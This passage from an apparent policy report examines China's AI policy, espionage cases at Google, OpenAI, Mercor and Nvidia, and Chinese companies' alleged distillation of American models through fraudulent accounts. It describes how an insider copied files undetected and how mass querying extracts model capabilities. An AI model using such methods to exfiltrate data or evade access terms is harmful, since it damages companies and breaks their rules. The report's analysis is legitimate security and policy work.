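- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights;
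- it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

In October no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first test. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had met the second test. The third test is so vague that it could cover many more. Because the rule would exempt technology that is already public, companies have a reason to publish new models before it becomes final.

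The first threshold is the same as the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the Commerce Ministry said it had consulted international practice. Western policy work therefore appears to have shaped the rule by giving Chinese officials a convenient number rather than by alerting them to the issue.

The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but it may have other motives. ChinaTalk describes the export catalogue as a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries, and the same draft covers solar panels and gene therapies. A government can want to control a valuable export without thinking that it will decide the balance of power. Still, officials who write special rules for the weights of the ten best models already know, without reading Western essays, that those weights are valuable.

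Chinese companies have become less open too. In November Alibaba released its flagship Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights, though it promised to release smaller versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. The reporters Ding and Anderson connect such decisions to the draft export rules, and note that Tencent and Moonshot had weakened the hacking abilities of their latest models. But Alibaba had begun to hold back weights long before the draft. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, dates the change to Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and attributes it to Alibaba's wish to earn $100 billion a year in cloud revenue, since the company cannot easily charge for a model that anyone can download. The export rules may have strengthened a decision that Alibaba already had good business reasons to make.

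### Is Beijing racing?

Those who doubt that Beijing is racing to artificial general intelligence accept that it takes AI seriously, but think it has other goals for the technology. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the race a powerful but misleading story. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers compete mainly to make AI efficient, get it widely used and build it into cars, phones and robots. The government's "AI Plus" programme also promotes wide use, with plans for factories, schools, hospitals and public services. American chip controls add to the pressure for efficiency by limiting the compute available to Chinese companies.

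Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip is the strongest evidence for this view. Brookings reports that after Washington relaxed its restrictions on selling the chip to China, Beijing limited imports to favour Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected AGI in two or three years and thought coming second would be a disaster would presumably take every good chip on offer. Chinese AI companies still want more advanced chips, as Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes, so the limits hold back the companies that would have to win such a race. Beijing may have feared that Washington would cut off the supply again once China depended on it, but that is the reasoning of a government preparing for a contest that will last many years.

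The state also seems to have let Moonshot publish Kimi K3 in July 2026 without close scrutiny, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A leadership that saw AI as the new atomic bomb would probably not let a company give away a strong model's weights. The October draft suggests that this tolerance may be ending.

Apart from the Five-Year Plan, the best evidence on the other side is what companies and state-backed laboratories are doing. Alibaba has made AGI its primary goal, and its chief executive wants 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity worldwide by 2032. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said it had a system that fed its own experience back into training and had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code.

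Neither of the last two described this as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Qian therefore warns against judging China's intentions by counting references to AGI in official documents. A laboratory that automates its programming gets the benefits whether or not it believes superintelligence will follow. The same warning applies to the Jamestown Foundation, which takes general phrases about frontier research and industrial upgrading as evidence of ambitions for AGI.

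Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. The interest comes largely from scientists and companies who present their research in terms the state already likes. AGI is missing from the executive summary of the Five-Year Plan, and the government's 2026 agenda still prioritizes concrete uses of AI. Many leading Chinese researchers also expect human-level AI to need experience of the physical world through robots, which would take much longer than the software-driven explosion that American companies predict.

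We think the 2026 evidence best fits the view that Beijing wants China at the frontier of AI and no longer treats AGI as a foreign fantasy. There is no public sign, however, that it has committed to reaching AGI first at the expense of almost everything else. A secret programme could exist, since outsiders do not know how much compute China has or what much of it is used for. In July, four ChinaTalk contributors gave estimates from 10% to 45% for the chance that the state would keep a Chinese model as capable as Mythos to itself.

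### What could still change Chinese policy

Beijing now learns little from the general claim that AI will decide the balance of power. Its officials have heard the claim many times and seem to have accepted part of it. More specific information could still matter, particularly if it contradicted the assumptions behind current Chinese policy.

Unreleased capabilities are the clearest case. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release because of its hacking abilities and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. By August 2026 Chinese officials feared that the United States could use it as a weapon and wanted to know why China could not have access, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. Chen named the model in September, and the draft ban on exporting attack tools followed in October. This sequence suggests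 that Beijing reacts more strongly to a particular model that can break into its networks than to predictions about superintelligence. However, Mythos may not have caused the ban, because Chinese models were also getting better at hacking.

Anthropic's public restrictions on Mythos helped alarm the officials. Disclosing details that remain private could have a larger effect. If Beijing learned that an unreleased model could reliably break into a certain kind of Chinese power-station controller, it would know what to fix first and might also decide it needed a similar model quickly.

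Planned American actions are just as sensitive. In July 2026 Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese developers that had stolen intellectual property. The Business Times reports that officials in Beijing began to draw up responses, including sanctions on American AI companies. In 2020 China had similarly added algorithms to its export-control list after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. Beijing knew of both threats because American officials had made them in public. Advance notice of a new chip restriction would be even more useful, because Chinese companies could buy or rent what they needed before it took effect.

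It is harder to judge whether forecasts of when AGI will arrive would alert Beijing. Chinese readers have seen plenty of predictions of 2027 or soon after, and another one would hardly change national policy. A forecast would matter more if it came with unpublished evidence, such as results showing that a company's models could already do most of its research. Such results would challenge the view that human-level AI has to wait for robots, and so also the case for developing AI slowly and turning away foreign chips.

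The source matters as well. Some Zhihu users suspected that *AI 2027* was an attempt to influence American policy, and the Global Times dismissed Amodei's essay as containment in disguise. They could make these claims because both works were written to persuade the public. An internal company memo giving the same dates would be much harder to dismiss, because it would not have been meant for outsiders.

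## Known thefts and intrusions at AI companies

Beijing would learn more from an AI company's private files than from another published essay, so it matters who has taken such files and for whom. The best-documented case is a large theft from Google by an insider, someone with authorised access who passes information on without permission. Hackers have also broken into OpenAI and one of the industry's data suppliers. Other hackers have targeted AI researchers and policy specialists. American officials suspect that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive worked for Chinese intelligence. Only some of these cases have a known link to China, and the evidence linking them to the Chinese state is weaker.

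### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree. He worked for several technology companies before Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, and he became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He helped develop the data centres in which Google trains AI models, which gave him access to confidential documents about them.

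Ding began copying Google's internal documents on 21 May 2022, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that he copied text from the documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. He continued until April or early May 2023.

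Accounts of how much he took differ, partly because they count different things. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports more than 500 files in the first set of charges and more than 1,000 in the second. Courthouse News reports 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages. Much of this material was confidential but not a trade secret. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that more than 2,000 pages contained trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives only 105 pages, which may be a mistake for 105 documents.

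The trade secrets described how to build and run the machines that train large models. They covered the design of Google's TPU chips, its systems based on graphics processors, and a custom network card that moves data quickly inside a supercomputer. They also covered the software that lets chips communicate and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Justice Department did not list model weights among the secrets.

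Ding wanted to use the files in business. Around June 2022, within weeks of the first upload, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company. He visited it late that year, and prosecutors said he began attending investor meetings in about December. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large AI models. Prosecutors said he didn't tell Google about either company. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 mentioned his experience with Google's platform of ten thousand processors and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While he was in China promoting the company, an intern scanned his badge at Google several times so that he would seem to be at work.

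Google found the main theft because Ding was trying to raise money. According to the indictment of March 2024, the company noticed in early December 2023 that he had uploaded other files while in China. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material in his possession. He did not mention the files he had uploaded earlier, which he downloaded to his personal computer later that month, less than two weeks before he resigned. At the end of December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then suspended his access, searched the records of his past activity and found what he had copied.

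By that time, nineteen months had passed since the first upload and almost eight since the last. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* correctly credits Google with detecting and reporting the theft, but the company did not notice the main copying while it was going on. Google would have had less reason to look if a thief had passed the same files to an intelligence officer and never boasted to investors.

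### What the jury and the judge decided

A second indictment, in February 2025, described seven categories of trade secrets and charged Ding with one count of theft and one count of economic espionage for each. Only the espionage counts required prosecutors to prove that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government or an "instrumentality" of one, meaning a body that the government controls. The maximum sentence was ten years for each count of theft and fifteen for each count of espionage.

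On 29 January 2026, after an eleven-day trial in San Francisco, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. It deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyers had argued that many Google employees and contractors could see a large part of the documents, and that nobody had shown he had used them commercially.

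The Justice Department announced the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. Its evidence of benefit to the Chinese government came mostly from late 2023. That year, Ding had applied to a Shanghai government "talent plan" for attracting skilled people to China, and wrote that he wanted to help the country reach the international level in computing infrastructure. The department also said he intended to help two state-controlled entities develop an AI supercomputer and design machine learning chips.

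Ding had finished the uploads by spring 2023, but the evidence of his plans to work with state bodies came from September and October. At a hearing after the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria called it a "real stretch" for a jury to infer from the later plans what Ding had intended months earlier.

Prosecutors responded that Ding could already have had the plan in May 2022, when he started copying. They also argued that his download of the files in December 2023, after he had sought out the state bodies, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April 2023, and that prosecutors had never asked the jury to treat the download as a theft. One of Ding's lawyers said that a few sentences at trial could have fixed this.

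In June, Chhabria refused to throw out the theft convictions or order a new trial, but put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In his view, the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

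Prosecutors had almost two years between the first indictment and the trial to look for an arrangement between Ding and the Chinese state, but they presented no evidence that one existed when he copied the files. The judge's finding is therefore stronger than a ruling that they narrowly missed a high standard of proof. It cannot exclude a secret arrangement, but anyone who cites the case as proof that Beijing stole Google's technology is relying on the verdicts that the judge overturned.

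On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and exceeded the recommended range of zero to six months. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Federal guidelines recommend longer sentences when a theft causes a larger financial loss, so the low range suggests that the court attributed little measurable loss to this one. The loss could be small even if the documents were valuable, because Google still had its technology and Ding had not yet built a competing supercomputer with it.

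In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The State Department can do this without meeting a criminal court's standard of proof, so the sanctions do not reinstate the espionage finding. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

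The theft is proven, subject to the appeal, and the intended beneficiaries were Ding and his Chinese business, Zhisuan. The trial produced no evidence that the Chinese state obtained the files through Zhisuan. It might eventually have done so, because a Chinese company probably could not refuse if the security services asked for its files.

### The breaches at OpenAI and Mercor

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, citing sources who said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

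The forum could have been a good source of algorithmic insights, because engineers tell one another in a few sentences what has worked and what hasn't. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so conversations from that period could have been valuable to competitors. But nobody has published what the hacker read, and the discussions may also have included a lot of speculation and gossip.

Nobody has shown that the OpenAI breach was linked to China or any other state. That conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's own judgement, because the company did not ask the FBI to investigate. Even a private hacker can sell what he finds. After the breach, Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. His later essay shows the same concern, but the breach supports only his claim that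 security was weak.

The breach of Mercor in spring 2026 exposed a different kind of information. A competitor who obtained the examples that AI companies commission from human specialists could see which skills a company was trying to teach its models and how it wanted the tasks done. If the examples were complete enough, the competitor could also train on them. But we can't infer from the amount of data taken how much of it was useful for training.

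Intelligence officials suspect that China hacks into large data sets around the world partly to train its AI models, Mint reports. If they are right, a company like Mercor would be an attractive target, but that wouldn't show who broke into Mercor or who has the data now. Criminals also steal company data to sell it or demand a ransom.

Both breaches show how an AI company can put its weights behind several layers of protection and still lose secrets through its chat system or through a contractor whose security it does not control. OpenAI's engineers needed a place to talk to one another, and companies that buy training data have to tell the supplier what they want.

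### Attempts on researchers and policy specialists

In September 2026 Google published findings on Chinese actors who target AI research. Google is well placed to notice such activity because it defends its own networks and those of many customers, and it can report attacks that never lead to an arrest. But it also competes with China's AI companies, and outsiders usually cannot examine all the technical evidence a company uses to attribute an attack.

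"Chinese actors" is also a broad category. Private contractors and hackers in China often work alongside professional intelligence officers, according to Mint. An investigator may trace an attack to a group in China without learning who ordered it. An attack on a research team is also evidence of what the attackers wanted, but it doesn't show what they obtained.

A hacking group that security researchers call TA419 has targeted people who study AI policy with phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get recipients to reveal a password or open a harmful file. The label refers to a pattern of activity that analysts attribute to the same hackers, and does not by itself identify a government. People who receive phishing messages do not necessarily fall for them.

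Policy specialists do not normally hold weights or training code. They have drafts, private forecasts, meeting notes and correspondence with officials. Their selection as victims matters for the argument about withholding because somebody evidently considers this strategic information worth stealing, even though much discussion of AI policy is public. The private material could reveal which new chip restriction Washington is seriously considering, or what an expert thinks but would not say publicly.

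This gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Hackers would have little reason to break into specialists' email if all the useful discussion were already public, so there is still something to protect. But if an author emails a sensitive memo to thirty colleagues instead of publishing it, it can be stolen from any of their inboxes. Many of those colleagues work at universities and small research organisations, which cannot spend as much on security as Google.

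Chinese state-linked hackers also use phishing against targets outside AI. Mint reports that in October 2026 the FBI announced it had seized phishing tools that such hackers had used against targets including an American power company, airports in Japan and Poland, and two Taiwanese universities. A university that finds Chinese hackers in its email therefore cannot assume they were after its AI research.

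### The Nvidia affair

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, had an affair with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman (no relation), that became public in November 2026. International Business Times' *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Probe Into Jensen Huang After Affair Admission*, citing the New York Times, reports that she had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's chips in two years.

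American intelligence officials concluded that the Chinese government had recruited Alice Huang to gather information, according to the same report. The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia*, a Reuters summary, adds the claim that she was in contact with an official of China's top spy agency for more than a year during the affair. But unnamed insiders later said American agencies had come to see her as an informant for the Ministry of State Security rather than a fully trained spy, according to stol.it's *US-Behörden ermitteln seit 2024 gegen Nvidia-Partner Megaspeed*.

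The difference matters less than it may seem, because the ministry uses many low-level informants as well as better-placed sources. An untrained person can repeat a useful conversation, but a trained officer would be more likely to know how to copy a phone without leaving traces. Mint reports that officials in Singapore suspect the ministry recruited her after she became close to Jensen Huang. If so, Chinese intelligence exploited an existing relationship rather than arranging it. China denies the spying accusations.

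On 8 November Nvidia's board opened an investigation into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In the same statement, before the investigation had produced any findings, the board said it had no reason to believe that national security or the company's secrets had been compromised. Huang resigned within days, but had his job back by the time he testified to Congress in December.

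He told members of the House on 1 December that he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy and had never given her sensitive information about Nvidia. AP's *Jensen Huang testifies publicly as the scrutiny of Nvidia deepens* reports that he also said he had sometimes left his phones and computers with her, but had no reason to think anyone had taken anything from them or tampered with them. This admission makes his memory of what he told her less important, because someone alone with an unlocked laptop can get information from it without the owner's help.

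At a Senate hearing two days later, he said he had since returned those devices to Nvidia. When a senator asked whether the Senate could have them forensically examined, he answered, "I'd love to cooperate", according to AP's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026). An examination might show whether anyone copied files or installed spying software. Finding nothing would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a skilled intruder can remove traces and the devices may have been used for months afterward.

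Some politicians spoke as if the question were already settled. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opens the hearing by saying that "our national security was jeopardized". President Trump said that Huang's return posed no national security risk and that the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence Huang had broken the law. But Huang could have behaved lawfully and still lost information to a spy. Trump also reportedly owns Nvidia shares worth between $13 million and $62 million (stol.it), which is a reason not to rely on his word alone.

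It is unclear what Chinese intelligence would have wanted from Jensen Huang. Nigel Inkster, the former MI6 director of operations, thought Huang would be a target because he was close to Trump and could influence American policy on chip exports to China. If so, the most useful information might have been about the White House's plans rather than processor designs.

Smuggled chips would give China more compute, but they would not show that anyone had passed it Nvidia's secrets. Washington put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist on 23 November, after a long investigation into whether the company had diverted Nvidia's chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys export rules. Nvidia's Jensen Huang conceded at the Senate hearing that smugglers had probably got some Nvidia chips into China.

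### Few known thefts of model weights

In its report on Representative Ro Khanna's September 2026 letters to AI companies, Reuters noted that there were few known cases of stolen model weights. This is the most important gap in the public record, because the people most worried about Chinese espionage fear that weights will be stolen. Ding stole descriptions of hardware and software, and the hacker at OpenAI reportedly never reached the systems that held the models.

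The size of the files is part of the explanation. Ding could paste documents into a notes application a page at a time, but he could not have copied a frontier model that way. Even at a full megabyte per page, his 14,000 pages would have come to 14 gigabytes, and a three-terabyte model is more than 200 times that size. Sending that much data out of a company at once should be easier to notice than the year of small uploads that Google missed.

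The large size of model weights does not fully protect them from theft, however. The hackers who broke into Mercor took four terabytes, about as much data as the weights of a leading model, though a frontier developer presumably protects its weights much better than a supplier protects its training data. Thefts can also stay hidden for years, so the small number of known cases is only limited reassurance.

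The table sets out the main cases by the kind of information involved and the strength of the public evidence.

| Case | Class of information | Suspected or proven beneficiary | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Chip designs and data-centre software | Ding and his business in China | Theft proven in court, with an appeal under way; intended benefit to the Chinese state not proven |
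| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Staff discussions, probably including algorithmic insights | Unknown | Breach reported by the press; no link to a state shown |
| Mercor, 2026 | Training data | Unknown | Theft by hackers known; not in itself evidence of Chinese involvement |
| Google's findings, September 2026 | AI research | Chinese actors | A company's account of targeting, which does not by itself prove a loss |
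| TA419's phishing | Strategic information held by policy specialists | Whoever directs the group | Attribution by security researchers; targeting does not prove a loss |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Unknown, possibly company secrets or US policy plans | Ministry of State Security, according to US officials | Official suspicion; no loss of information proven |

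## What reaches China through model outputs, publications and people

A Chinese company can learn from OpenAI or Google without a thief inside either one, by querying their models, reading their papers, downloading any weights they release and hiring their former staff. Querying a model to build a competitor breaks the seller's terms of service, but the other methods are mostly ordinary business practices.

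### How answers become training data

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that in the original form of distillation, a weaker "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" gives to the possible answers. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might give Canberra 96%, Sydney 3% and everything else 1%. A student that trains on these numbers learns that Canberra is the answer and that Sydney is the most likely wrong answer.

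Customers of a commercial model usually see only the word "Canberra", so companies now mostly use a simpler method. Suppose a company wants its model to write better software. It collects tens of thousands of programming tasks and sends them to the stronger model. It runs the returned programs, discards those that fail, and trains its own model to predict the remaining programs word by word.

A teacher model can also help train another model without supplying answers for it to copy. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a written rubric. A company can use such grades as rewards when training its own model by reinforcement learning.

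Training a student model on a teacher model's answers does not copy the whole teacher. The answers do not contain the teacher's weights, so the student's developer must already have a capable model and the chips and engineers to train it further. The student also improves mainly in the subjects its developer's prompts cover. If every prompt concerns software, the student will gain little of the teacher's ability in contract law.

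Toner told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each concluded that Chinese companies broke its terms of service by using its models to train competing ones. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

However, breaking a contract is not necessarily stealing a trade secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, which could cover accounts opened under false pretences, but it expressly allows reverse engineering. An American company would also have to show that its model's answers revealed something it had kept secret, even though it sells those answers to anyone who pays. Toner thought distillation could qualify as trade secret theft if it let a company recreate a competitor's training data.

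### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for just over 150,000, about 1% of the total. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and Party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to teach its own models to avoid censored topics.

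If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 words, they would total 16 billion words, less than 1% of the several trillion that Toner gives for a frontier model's training data. Distilled answers therefore cannot replace most of the text a model learns from. They are useful because they concentrate on skills that models learn poorly from ordinary web pages.

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and other companies' reports of the same activity. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

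This account is specific enough to be credible. But Anthropic described its records without publishing them, it competes with all three companies, and it used the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. It made the accusation in a letter to American lawmakers, Lawfare reports. By these figures, they used Claude more in six weeks than the other three companies had in all the activity Anthropic described in February.

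### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused six companies of using millions of requests since at least late 2024 to extract billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The table summarises their claims. The details on Z.AI come from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

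| Company | American models it allegedly used | What it allegedly wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, writing and legal work in R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Many, including GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 | Software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Versions of Claude, and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation |
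| MiniMax | Versions of Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and software engineering in M2 |
| StepFun | Versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and independent action in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies' list of companies and models comes without the logs, account records or test results that outsiders would need to check it. Some of the dates also conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and two of the twelve, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, but the period they give still ends before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released.

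They also count some activity that needed no deception or was not distillation. Moonshot's alleged sources include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for everyday software work, which may break Anthropic's rules but does not by itself train a model.

These problems don't clear the companies, and Anthropic had already given a more detailed account of three of the companies. The agencies may have evidence they cannot publish. But the advisory is an official allegation, and it is rather careless in places. The agencies also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. Knowing about the campaigns is much less than directing them, and it doesn't answer Toner's question of whether the government helped.

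### The replies from China

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no factual or legal basis. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and accused Washington of double standards, because American companies distill Chinese models too. It also objected to terms of service that exclude whole regions, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

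DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press for its report, carried by Broadband Breakfast as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The three companies accused in February had not replied to Fox News for *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* either. But DeepSeek had addressed an earlier form of the accusation. It told the referees of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web pages in its training data would have included some AI-written text.

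The ministry is right that American companies also distill other companies' models. Elon Musk has admitted that his company xAI used OpenAI's outputs (Moon 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). Thinking Machines, another American company, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, which gave Thinking Machines a legal way to learn from the model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models.

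### How much distillation helps

Toner said in April that public information does not show how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. She inferred from the scale of the campaigns that it must help somewhat, but thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies can follow American ones so quickly. Five months later, the three agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

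We think Toner's reading is better supported. A company may send millions of prompts because the answers are cheap, even if its model would be almost as good without them. Anthropic's representative Jacob Klein told Fox News that the gain was "meaningful" and "substantial", but that the company could not quantify it precisely.

People who follow model training closely tend to see distillation as useful but replaceable. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) explains that training on a frontier model's answers gives a student model a good start before reinforcement learning, so it needs fewer examples to begin reasoning well, but predicts that losing access to these answers would not greatly hamper Chinese companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies most, because giants such as ByteDance have plenty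 of their own data.

The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish whether one model was distilled from another. Moonshot introduced K3 on 16 July 2026, and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios soon accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's answers, but it doesn't show how they got there, since people post many such answers online.

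The timing also limits what Fable 5 could have contributed. Anthropic's Fable 5 system card is dated June 2026, weeks before K3 appeared. Moonshot could have refined K3 on Fable's answers in that time, but it could hardly have trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers found the evidence lacking and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

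In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues propose a more systematic way to measure distillation, which includes testing whether a model gets its own identity wrong, as K3 did. The results can suggest where a model's training text came from, but not how much worse the model would have been without it. Measuring that would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the American answers and one without. Only the Chinese companies could do this with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result.

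There is also some indirect evidence that Chinese developers contribute work of their own to distilled models. In April the White House maintained that distilled models do not reproduce the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. If a distilled model outperforms the original, its developers must have added something beyond what they distilled.

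### What companies still publish

American companies used to publish much more about their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of text it was trained on. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Google later began to hide Gemini's full reasoning too, according to Interconnects. Full reasoning is excellent training data because a student model can learn from every step, not only from the final answer.

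The companies still publish test results and their policies for managing severe risks. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. A Chinese developer can adopt these descriptions as goals for its own model, but they don't include a method for achieving those goals.

An announcement can help competitors even if it doesn't explain the method. OpenAI did not explain how to build o1, but it said the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Competitors then knew that this approach worked. DeepSeek, which had already been using reinforcement learning to teach models mathematics, credited o1 in its paper on R1 four months later. DeepSeek also described its own method in much more detail than OpenAI had, so American developers could learn from it.

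A norm against publishing would have to cover such announcements to stop this kind of exchange, but OpenAI could hardly sell a reasoning model without telling customers that it reasons.

### Open weights in both directions

A company that releases a model's weights reveals more than it would by selling the model's answers. Anyone can see how the developer arranged the model's layers. They can also read the probabilities behind every word, which makes the original form of distillation possible. The weights do not include the training data or the failed experiments that led to the final design.

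DeepSeek has both used and released open-weight models. Along with R1, it released six smaller models, made by training open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba on R1's answers. This added a Chinese laboratory's capability to an American company's model, and anyone could download the result.

Developers increasingly use open-weight models as teachers for distillation. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, expects this trend to continue and suggests that these models may be easier to distill from because developers can modify them. A Chinese company that can learn from a good open-weight model has less need for Claude or GPT. Distilling from open-weight models also makes it harder to tell whose work a model contains. If Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot is correct, some of what Thinking Machines learned from Kimi K2.5 may have originally come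 from Claude.

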